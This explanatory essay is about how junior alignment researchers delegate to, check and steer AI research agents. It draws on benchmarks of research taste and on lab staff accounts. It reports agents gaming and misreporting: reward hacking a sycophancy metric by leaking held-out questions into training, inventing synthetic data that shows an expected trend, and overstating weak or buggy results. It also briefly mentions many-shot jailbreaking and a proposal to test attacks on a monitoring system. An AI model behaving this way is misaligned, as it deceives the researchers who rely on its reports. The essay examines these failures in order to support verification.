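# Directing and verifying AI research agents as a skill for junior alignment researchers

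## How agents run alignment experiments and what junior researchers used to do

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether a given system does so. Part of the field is theoretical, but many newcomers join its experimental side. An experimenter takes a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, changes its training or instructions, and measures the effect on a behaviour such as lying or helping with dangerous requests. Nearly all of this work is done in software, which AI models can now write and operate. A research agent is an AI model with tools (a command line, a code editor, access to computing hardware) that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human input. A run is one stretch of this work on a set task, lasting hours or days.

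When agents run the experiments, the researcher still has three jobs. Delegating means turning a research question into a task, a metric and limits that an agent can work with. Checking means finding out whether the agent's reported result is true and answers the question. Steering means redirecting, stopping or extending the work while the agent is doing it. This change probably matters most for junior researchers, people in roughly their first two years of alignment research, because they used to do much of the work that agents now do.

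### One experiment, from question to conclusion

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Ask for the capital of Australia, and the model answers Canberra. Object that it is surely Sydney, and a sycophantic model apologises and gives way. Suppose a junior researcher wants to know whether fine-tuning would make this rarer. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, and here the examples would show an assistant politely keeping to a correct answer. (The experiment is hypothetical, and so are its numbers.)

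To answer the question, the researcher needs a metric, the number that scores the work. An obvious choice is a caving rate, the percentage of initially correct answers that the model drops when the user objects. A model that has trained on the Canberra example may have memorised it, so the caving rate has to come from a held-out evaluation, a test whose data neither the training nor the agent is meant to touch.

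A harder test uses questions of a different kind from those in training. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran a small experiment like this and summarised it in its *Notes* in April 2026. Its researchers fine-tuned four models to follow instructions about how they write out their reasoning, then tested them on tasks unlike those in the training data. Average compliance on these tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The gain was modest, but improvement on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the models had learned something general.

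Around 2023, a junior researcher would have built the sycophancy experiment by hand. John Hughes, who was a trainee that year in MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, and Ethan Perez, who mentors fellows there, describe the routine in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*. They recommend starting in a "de-risk mode", where the researcher tries to learn as quickly as possible whether an idea works at all, usually in a notebook (a document that mixes code with its output). For many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, this first test took about 50 lines of notebook code. Once an idea passes this test, they move the code into proper scripts and have colleagues review it. Moving the code often exposes bugs, since notebook code can be run in the wrong order.

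Much of the labour lay in small technical choices, any of which could spoil the result. A commenter under the guide lists mistakes to avoid:

- trying only one learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes), where the commenter would try at least four, from 0.00001 to 0.0003;
- taking the first few hundred items of a data set that nobody has shuffled, which is not the same as taking a random sample;
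- leaving out the marker that tells the model where an answer ends;
- giving up on fine-tuning after fewer than a thousand examples.

In the sycophancy experiment, the missing end marker might produce a model that answers correctly and then rambles, and a crude scoring script could count the rambling as caving. The researcher would discover this by reading the model's answers. The commenter mainly debugs this way, by printing the outputs, plotting the training curves, and investigating anything that looks surprising.

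Around the start of 2025, Hughes and Perez wrote that coding assistants were essential, but they had less success with agents. They tried Devin, an automated software engineer that cost $500 a month, and it got stuck on a code-formatting check because it had the wrong version of Python.

By late 2026 a researcher can write a page of instructions and have an agent build the rest of the experiment. The agent assembles the questions, writes the training and scoring scripts, tries different learning rates, fixes crashes and returns a report with graphs. In September 2026 OpenAI reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often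 in several sessions at once, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Work is divided in the same way outside the labs. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed some of METR's data using code written almost entirely by AI. ErnestScribbler and the AI conceived the analysis together, and ErnestScribbler alone wrote the post.

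Suppose the agent now reports that the caving rate has fallen from 40% to 28%. Whether that means anything depends on chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples, and a random seed is the number that fixes those choices. Repeat the training with another seed and the score will differ somewhat. The run-to-run spread is the size of that variation. There is a second difficulty: fine-tuning on almost anything may shift a model's behaviour a little, so the fair comparison is with a control, a copy of the model that has had the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text. With five seeds for each, the caving rates might look like this:

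| Seed | Trained to keep to correct answers | Trained on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 36% |
| 2 | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 28% | 33% |
| 4 | 38% | 43% |
| 5 | 32% | 37% |
| Average | 33% | 38% |

The agent's 28% was the luckiest of the five. The average improvement over the control is 5 points, and the standard deviation in each column is 4 points. The standard error of the difference between the averages is the square root of (16/5 + 16/5), or about 2.5 points. The improvement is about twice its standard error, which with so few seeds falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A researcher who had trained one model of each kind could have seen anything from a 15-point improvement (28 against 43) to a 5-point worsening (38 against 33).

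A junior researcher running those ten training jobs by hand had to queue, pay for and watch each one, and had good reason to stop at two when short of time. An agent can run the other eight with little extra effort, but someone still has to ask for them or notice that the report's results come from a single seed.

The caving rate is also a flawed metric, because a model that never changes its answer scores zero even though it rejects corrections when the user is right. An agent told to lower the rate may produce such a model, or may add the held-out questions to the training data. Both are reward hacking, which means improving a metric in a way that defeats its purpose. Also measuring how often the model accepts valid corrections would expose a model that never changes its answer.

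Metrics can mislead even when agents don't game them. In March 2026, METR examined code changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The tests measured whether the code worked, but the software's maintainers had further requirements and would have rejected roughly half of the changes.

The remaining step is to draw a conclusion. In 2023 the junior researcher drew the plots, made slides and argued for an interpretation. In 2026 the agent's report may already include an interpretation, and the researcher has to decide whether a difference between 33% and 38% supports a claim, needs another twenty seeds or should be dropped.

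### Fellowship, mentor, first paper

Junior researchers have usually entered the field by learning some machine-learning engineering, for instance through the ARENA curriculum, then joining a fellowship such as MATS, where they carried out a project under an established researcher and published it as their first paper. After his fellowship, Hughes worked with Perez as an independent researcher. A good project could also lead to a job at a lab, and Hughes and Perez present their shared code partly as practice for people who want to apply for one.

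Mentors had clear preferences about whom they worked with. In earlier advice that the guide cites, Perez gave "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight in describing a strong collaborator. Selecting for this made sense when slow programming held up a project, but it is also the ability that agents have done the most to make widely available.

Mentors seem to have passed on little of their judgment through formal teaching. Fellows in Perez's group posted daily updates in a shared channel and often held a short daily meeting with close collaborators. They kept a table of every experiment, with a page for each where they recorded figures and thoughts as they went, and turned these into slides for their mentors. They began a project by listing every experiment they could think of and asking colleagues for comments. Before each experiment, the group asked what result they expected, whether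 it would be useful to know, whether there was something more interesting to do, and whether they were changing too many variables at once.

A fellow could learn the same day that a proposed experiment was dull, and could learn at the next slide presentation that they had misread a graph. These corrections concerned something the fellow had just built and understood. Junior researchers plausibly acquired their mentors' judgment mainly through such small corrections to their own work. The evidence is thin, though, because the guide describes the habits of one mentor's circle and is about speed rather than learning. Habits also varied by field. A commenter who mentors work on the internal mechanisms of models said that experiments there often take minutes or even seconds, so a fellow may run many in a day.

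Agents change this arrangement even where the fellowship, the mentor and the weekly slides remain. A fellow can now bring a mentor ten finished experiments without having debugged any of them. *Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay from early 2025, predicted a similar change, in which automation turns everyone into a middle manager and AI project leads ask the human for guidance. The essay also warns against "AI slop" and advises researchers to keep developing their taste by reading human writing from before 2023.

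### How long a task agents can complete

METR's yardstick for agents is the time horizon. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their chance of success as tasks get longer. In its basic form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls off with length, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with a set of much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra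 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is a rough figure, since most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than in January, when METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months.

A competent person could probably do the sycophancy experiment within a working week, but that estimate is in human time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people in that comparison are experts new to the project, closer to a freelancer than to a colleague who knows the code. An agent's 50% success rate at its time horizon is an average over tasks that can differ widely in how often it succeeds. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over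 two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. A researcher who could tell in advance which tasks an agent would succeed at would get far more out of it.

The exact time horizon is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older test set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The trend is more reliable. When ErnestScribbler varied METR's treatment of the human completion times in several ways, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples also don't necessarily mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of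 AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The larger reservation for a junior researcher is that METR's main suite consists of well-specified problems that a computer can score, and research questions are seldom like that. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeed on 46% of the research tasks that OpenAI's own staff give them and that would take a person two to four hours. By the estimate that Cotra reports, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a similar success rate early in 2026 on METR tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. The two measurements differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap is large.

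METR also asked models to design new evaluations, a task much like the junior researcher's choice of the caving rate and the control. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

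Agents are strongest at the building and debugging that used to fill a junior researcher's days, and weaker at deciding what to measure. This raises three questions about the skill of directing them. Is it different from research taste, the judgment about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what their results show? Can a newcomer learn it faster than taste? And does it depend on the experience of writing, running and debugging experiments oneself, which automation takes away?

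## What research taste means and how far experts agree on it

People use the phrase "research taste" for several kinds of judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) lists three, which are choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. The benchmark measures only how well models experiment on a fixed problem. In the sycophancy example, deciding to study whether fine-tuning helps is choosing a problem, adding a control that trains on unrelated text is designing an experiment, and deciding whether a difference between 33% and 38% supports a claim is interpreting results.

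Other definitions of research taste include different skills. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, divided research ability into taste and technique in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He used taste to mean picking good problems and good ways to attack them, and technique to mean carrying out the work, which in machine learning includes training models and programming well. Interpreting results doesn't fit neatly into either category. LessWrong's *Research Taste* (2025) defines taste as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry", which is closest to choosing problems.

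Neel Nanda, in *How I Think About My Research Process*, uses the term more broadly, to mean the judgment behind any open-ended decision in a project. That includes telling an interesting anomaly from noise, knowing when to abandon a line of work, and finding the one claim worth reporting in messy results. Besides gut feeling, Nanda includes explicit knowledge of a field's methods, a view of which problems matter, and enough conviction to survive setbacks, though he warns that people usually acquire the conviction long before their intuitions are good.

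Decision theory has a more exact way to describe much of this, the value of information. An experiment is worth the difference between how well the researcher can expect to do after seeing its result and how well they can expect to do by deciding now:

value of information = E[max over a of E(U | a, result)] − max over a of E(U | a)

where a is an action, such as starting or dropping a project, and U is its payoff. Suppose a full study of the sycophancy method would take four weeks, and would be worth ten weeks of work if the method succeeds on unfamiliar questions, which the researcher thinks 30% likely. Starting now has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 10 − 4, or −1 week, so the researcher should drop the idea and get zero. A pilot that reliably shows whether the method works would let the researcher go ahead only in the good case, for an expected payoff of 0.3 × (10 − 4), or 1.8 weeks. The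 pilot is worth running if it takes less time than that. A pilot on questions just like the training examples would probably succeed either way, so it is worth almost nothing.

Researchers rarely have such numbers. On this account, taste is a learned feel for what they would be, and so for which experiments would change the plan. Taste also involves both coming up with good experiments and recognising them when others propose them, and these two abilities may not go together.

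### How researchers have acquired taste

Olah thinks taste is probably harder to develop than technique, because a researcher has to finish a whole project to learn whether it was worth starting. Nanda compares developing taste to training a neural network, which starts out poor and needs many varied examples. Researchers get feedback on a bug, a plot or a single experiment within minutes or days, but they may wait months or years to find out whether they chose the right problem, so choosing problems is the slowest of the three parts to learn.

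A junior researcher who does one project per four-month fellowship would choose about six problems in two years, but might run hundreds of experiments. Each choice of problem is also hard to learn from, because a project can fail through bad luck or poor execution, and the researcher never sees how the alternatives would have turned out. For some alignment problems, it may never be clear whether the choice was good, because they concern risks from AI systems that do not exist yet. A mentor who spots a mistake in how the researcher interprets results can correct it quickly, but if the mentor also believes the false conclusion, it can go uncorrected until somebody fails to reproduce it.

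Mentors have been the main way to shorten the wait. Olah suggests that a newcomer list problems and ask a mentor to rate each from one to ten. They can discuss any disagreements, or the newcomer can run the experiment. Nanda advises predicting a mentor's answer before asking a question. If the prediction is wrong, he recommends paraphrasing the mentor's reasoning back to them and asking what is missing. For technique, Olah favours pair programming, in which two people write code together, because it passes on things that are hard to communicate otherwise.

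Olah and Nanda base this advice on experience, and neither compares trainees who followed it with trainees who did not. Both treat the mentor's opinion as a quick substitute for the outcome of the project, which works only if the opinion predicts the outcome well. One indirect test is whether experienced researchers agree with each other.

### How often safety researchers agree about proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out in *TASTE* to measure how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, which includes alignment. Because no correct answers were available, they used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard, so they also had to measure how often those researchers agreed with each other.

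They began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to address those questions. After several rounds of filtering, mostly by AI models, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to test whether a model that has worked inside a monitoring system and noticed details such as response delays can attack the system better than a model that knows only its specification.

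Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an independent research centre, rated the proposals. They had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, so they were not veteran mentors. Four of them rated each set of three proposals, as if they were mentors choosing projects for a four-month fellowship. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant something a MATS fellow might pitch over lunch, and 5 meant an idea at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Raters also marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, taking an hour for every five questions, and revised their scores.

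To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one rater's preference between two proposals with those of the two raters in the other discussion pair. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the rater | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, combines the effect of discussion with the effect of keeping only confident judgments. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, though it may have helped raters work out which of their opinions deserved confidence. Partners may also have come to agree more with each other but not with the other pair. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Strongly confident raters supplied fewer than a fifth of all the comparisons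 after discussion.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a rater was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. That figure approximates the agreement expected if a different researcher scored each proposal in a pair and the higher-scoring one were preferred. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. One rater supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers, although these were checked against other raters' scores.

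The 77% figure therefore describes clear cases. On an ordinary pair of proposals from this set, one rater's preference predicted another's barely better than chance. The filtering had removed many weak proposals, and 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3, so raters were often comparing proposals of similar quality. They would presumably have agreed more on a mix of excellent and very poor ones. But a fellow choosing a project is usually also comparing several plausible options.

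The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. No other model clearly beat chance. Models often favoured the proposal that answered the motivating question most directly, although they were told to ignore this. That fault matters less on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Fable 5 scored 69% on those. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of agents, so strength on those tests does not guarantee good judgment of proposals.

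### Whether choosing questions and designing studies come apart

TASTE's final score combines the choice of problem with the quality of the approach. Two other benchmarks from November 2026 separate the two, and they test whether models can produce good ideas rather than recognise them.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared these with the papers people published in 2026. One language model summarised every document under headings that included its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another judged which parts matched. Averaged over six models, the proposals matched the human papers 18% as often as the human papers matched one another.

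The agents chose the same problems as human researchers much more often than they chose the same approaches. For example, one pair of documents was about adapting a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions, after the environment changes. The human researchers updated a small set of added weights, while the agent left the model's weights unchanged and stored past observations for the model to look up.

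Much of this gap appears among human papers too, because an approach is more specific than a problem. In machine learning systems, 28% of the human papers shared a problem with another human paper, and only 4% shared an approach. For Llama 4 Scout, when each agent had an assigned topic, the figures were 10% and 0.9%. Matching human work is also a doubtful measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, yet it got the lowest ratings when eleven reviewers scored proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Those reviews are better evidence of a weakness in approach, because the AI proposals trailed the human papers by 20 points out of 100 on expected success and by 4 on presentation.

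Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political science. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. They showed 19 models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and asked each model 15 times for a proposal that paired an important causal question with a credible design. In blind comparisons, PhD candidates and AI graders then judged the proposals against condensed versions of Snyder's published work. GPT-4's design won only 9% of its comparisons, but almost all the frontier models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's designs more than half the time. The graders still found the newer models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

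The comparison may overrate the models' designs, because some of Snyder's papers are decades old and methods for establishing causes have improved since. It may also underrate the models' questions, because the papers were highly cited and so probably had unusually good ones. More fundamentally, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a meaningful target at all, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it.

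The benchmarks differ on which part is harder for AI, perhaps because they test different things. A new approach in machine learning often means inventing a method, while a good design in Hall and Myers's field often means finding a natural experiment, where circumstances have already split people into comparable groups, and researchers have known ways to look for one. Matching a published paper's problem is also much easier than asking a question that graders find important. Together the results suggest that a model can be good at one part of taste and poor at another. They are weaker evidence about people, because neither benchmark followed people as they learned. Nanda expects a researcher who improves at one part to improve at the others, because all of them draw on the same knowledge of the field.

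### When a trainee and a mentor disagree

If experienced researchers often disagree, a trainee who disagrees with a mentor may not be wrong. As a simple model, suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that two experts each choose it with probability a, independently of each other. They will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% would then mean that each expert is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%.

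Now take a trainee who is right 60% of the time and who disagrees with one of these experts. The chance that the expert is right is

0.4a / (0.4a + 0.6(1 − a))

which comes to 52% where experts agree 53% of the time, and 81% where they agree 77% of the time. On the ordinary pairs, then, the mentor's correction would teach the trainee almost nothing about who was right. The model is generous to the mentor in one respect, since experts with similar training probably share some mistakes, and these raise their agreement without making them more accurate. On the other hand, a mentor with long experience may judge better than TASTE's raters, none of whom had more than four years in the field.

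A mentor's reasons can be more useful than the verdict. Baig and colleagues recorded the raters' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one rater had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A mentor can correct such mistakes, and the trainee can verify the correction. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. But 21% arose because raters weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and a trainee can disagree with a mentor about those weights without being mistaken. Most of the rest came from unclear proposals or other causes.

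A bare rating from one to ten hides all these differences. A trainee who learns only to predict the ratings may copy one person's preferences, including the arbitrary ones. *TIGER* (2026) is built for personal preferences. It fits a separate model to each researcher's ratings of ideas and uses it to generate ideas that the researcher will like. That is reasonable for a tool that serves one researcher, but a teacher who wants to mark judgments as right or wrong needs cases on which several experts independently agree, and these are scarce. Even with the loose standard of one confident rater and a two-point gap, Baig and colleagues could use only 50 of their 135 proposals.

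## What laboratory staff report about managing agents

Benchmarks test agents on tasks that someone else has set up, so people who direct agents all day can describe more of the job, including which work they delegate and which they do themselves. Most of the detailed accounts come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents. Another comes from Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. The agents improved so much between mid-2025 and late 2026 that the date of each account matters nearly as much as its content.

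### What Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025

The most detailed account, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), dates from August 2025. It draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. About half of the respondents answered a post on an internal channel, and the rest were among 207 people the survey team messaged directly. Their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to reply.

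Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs a light check. In interviews, staff said they handed over tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained or boring. One praised Claude for any task where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another rarely used it for tasks that took under ten minutes.

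These habits fit a simple calculation. Suppose a task takes d minutes by hand, i minutes to explain to an agent and c minutes to check, and the agent gets it right with probability p. If the researcher redoes failed work by hand, the expected time with an agent is i + c + (1 − p)d, so delegating saves time when

i + c < p × d

An agent might need 10 minutes of explanation for a task that takes a person an hour, and get it right 70% of the time. If the person redoes the failures by hand, delegating saves 17 minutes on average when checking takes 15 minutes, but adds 13 when checking takes 45. Newcomers take longer to do the task by hand, so delegating will look worthwhile to them more often. But the calculation assumes that checking catches every failure, and newcomers will probably miss more of them.

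Some respondents lost time with Claude because they had to debug its code, which they found harder to understand than their own. Anthropic suggests that the people who saved time chose tasks they could verify quickly.

Staff mostly kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. Many said this boundary keeps shifting, and the logs support this. Between February and August 2025, the share of transcripts in which Claude helped to design or plan code rose from 1% to 10%, although planning code is a more limited task than choosing a research problem. Over the same period, the longest chain of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average.

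### Supervision and mentoring

Several interviewees worried that heavy use of Claude may erode the coding skills needed to supervise it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One worried less about losing the ability to do the tasks alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely for them. Another said the skills might erode because Claude goes straight to the fault when debugging, so the person learns less about the rest of the system. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but forms a picture of the whole system along the way.

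A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior engineer might propose, and that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Some staff now occasionally do tasks without Claude to maintain their skills. Others thought they were losing only skills they no longer needed. Establishing whether staff are actually losing skills would require experiments, not just interviews.

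The interviewees also said that mentoring had changed. People now went to Claude first with questions they used to take to colleagues, and one employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to it. A senior engineer was sad that junior people asked for help less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together.

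In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), another employee said that asking a colleague to help get a script running used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Such requests may also have helped junior alignment researchers find flaws in their experiments. A mentor who comes over to fix a crash can notice that the experiment lacks a control, whereas an agent asked to fix the crash may do so without mentioning the missing control.

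### Agents that run experiments

Anthropic's staff mainly described software engineering. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* is closer to alignment research, because it covers several months of using agents for interpretability experiments. The post is undated, but its examples involve GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it dates from roughly the same period as Anthropic's interviews.

Goodfire distinguishes developer agents, which build or fix software, from experimenter agents, which try to find something out. A developer agent should produce code that is robust and easy to maintain, while an experimenter agent should produce a finished experiment with a valid and informative conclusion. Most agents are better at software development because model developers have more examples of good software than of good experiments to train them on, more customers want software, and most benchmarks measure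 it.

A developer agent can run the software's tests and keep working until they pass. An experiment has no such tests, so the agent has to judge when to accept a negative result and when a positive one is too good to be true. Goodfire found its agents biased towards optimism:

- An agent that could not download a data set might make up synthetic data showing the trend it expected.
- An agent might describe an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 measures how well a classifier finds the right items on a scale from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 when half the items are positive.
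- An agent might accept 100% accuracy at face value when a bug had produced it.

In the sycophancy experiment, the last of these would be a caving rate of 0% that the agent reports as a triumph.

Goodfire reduced such errors by having a second model review the work as it happened or afterwards. In one case GPT-5 found a mistake in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the transcript. The post gives no figures for how many errors the reviewing models caught or missed.

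The agents also produced good work from very loose instructions. Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, access to Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and asked it to find interesting features, meaning internal patterns that correspond to something recognisable. Scribe found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA. This result was easy to confirm because researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already published that feature, but there would be no published result to check a new discovery against.

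Goodfire considers human verification the main bottleneck in scaling up agents' experiments, but it worries more about a backlog of unchecked code than of unchecked experiments. Once agents have written software too complicated for anyone to understand, people need agents to change it. Goodfire argues that an unreviewed experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on related questions. This is true only until someone relies on the result. Goodfire's researchers often launch a batch of follow-up experiments as soon as a first one succeeds, and if a bug caused the first success, the whole batch may be wasted.

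Much of the information an agent needs is also missing from the code. It may be in a chat thread about an earlier result or in a colleague's memory of a failed idea. Researchers at Goodfire therefore spend more of their time planning, writing down their reasoning, collecting background material and reviewing. The company expects researchers at all levels to take on more of the work of a principal investigator, the head of a research group. It recommends learning to direct agents by doing so alongside a colleague, much as Olah recommended pair programming for learning technique.

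### How much had changed by autumn 2026

The usage figures from 2025 are out of date. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and one employee had not written any code for about five months. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

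Staff were also intervening less. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so an error that nobody noticed might count as a success. By May 2026, Claude agents had also run a whole alignment project, for which people supplied only the problem and the scoring rules.

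*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives a broader estimate. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is not directly comparable with the 0–20% of work that staff said they could fully delegate a year earlier, because those figures were people's opinions of their own work, and work that Claude leads under supervision may still need plenty of checking. The rise since February is more informative than the level, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout.

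OpenAI's figures are consistent with these reports. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company calculates its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Both figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall research progress to grow more slowly than such measures.

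Udinmwen also reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model. A researcher who assumed all programming was safe to delegate would often be wrong, and some of the monitoring that looks like a human job is among the tasks agents do best.

### Choosing the next research step

*When AI builds itself* describes a test of the judgment researchers need to steer agents. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned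 out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

The judge preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases, and the proposal from Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, in 64%. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

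Anthropic defines the percentage as the share of cases in which the judge thought Claude's step was better than the researcher's. Press reports have described the result in different ways. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, for example, reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time, which sounds like a rate of agreement. The dates refer to the models, since the sessions all took place in 2026.

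More importantly, Anthropic chose these cases because the researcher had gone wrong. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time, which also shows that the judge did not automatically favour Claude.

The two results can give a rough idea of how a model would do overall. If a share q of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model's step is better with probability

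0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If one decision in five is a detour, this comes to 29%. It reaches 50% only if about two-thirds of decisions are detours. The calculation is crude, because the 20% combines several models and many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves. Still, a researcher who always took the model's advice would avoid many detours but would also replace many good decisions with ones that were no better. To benefit, the researcher has to recognise when the advice is an improvement, without knowing how the session will end.

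### How far to trust the estimates

Staff can probably report what they delegate more accurately than how much faster it makes them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, its risk report described a much smaller overall effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

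Both estimates could be right. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up part of a process makes the whole process faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the faster part took up, and s is how many times faster it has become. If s is 4, the whole process is less than twice as fast whenever f is below two-thirds. The remaining time might go on waiting for training to finish, deciding what to do next or checking results. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

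People may also count work that matters little. In a May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, because speed can mislead. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but hardly helps the project. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, and gave dashboards as an example. The March poll covered only projects that people would have pursued anyway. This reduces the problem, but such projects can still include unnecessary dashboards.

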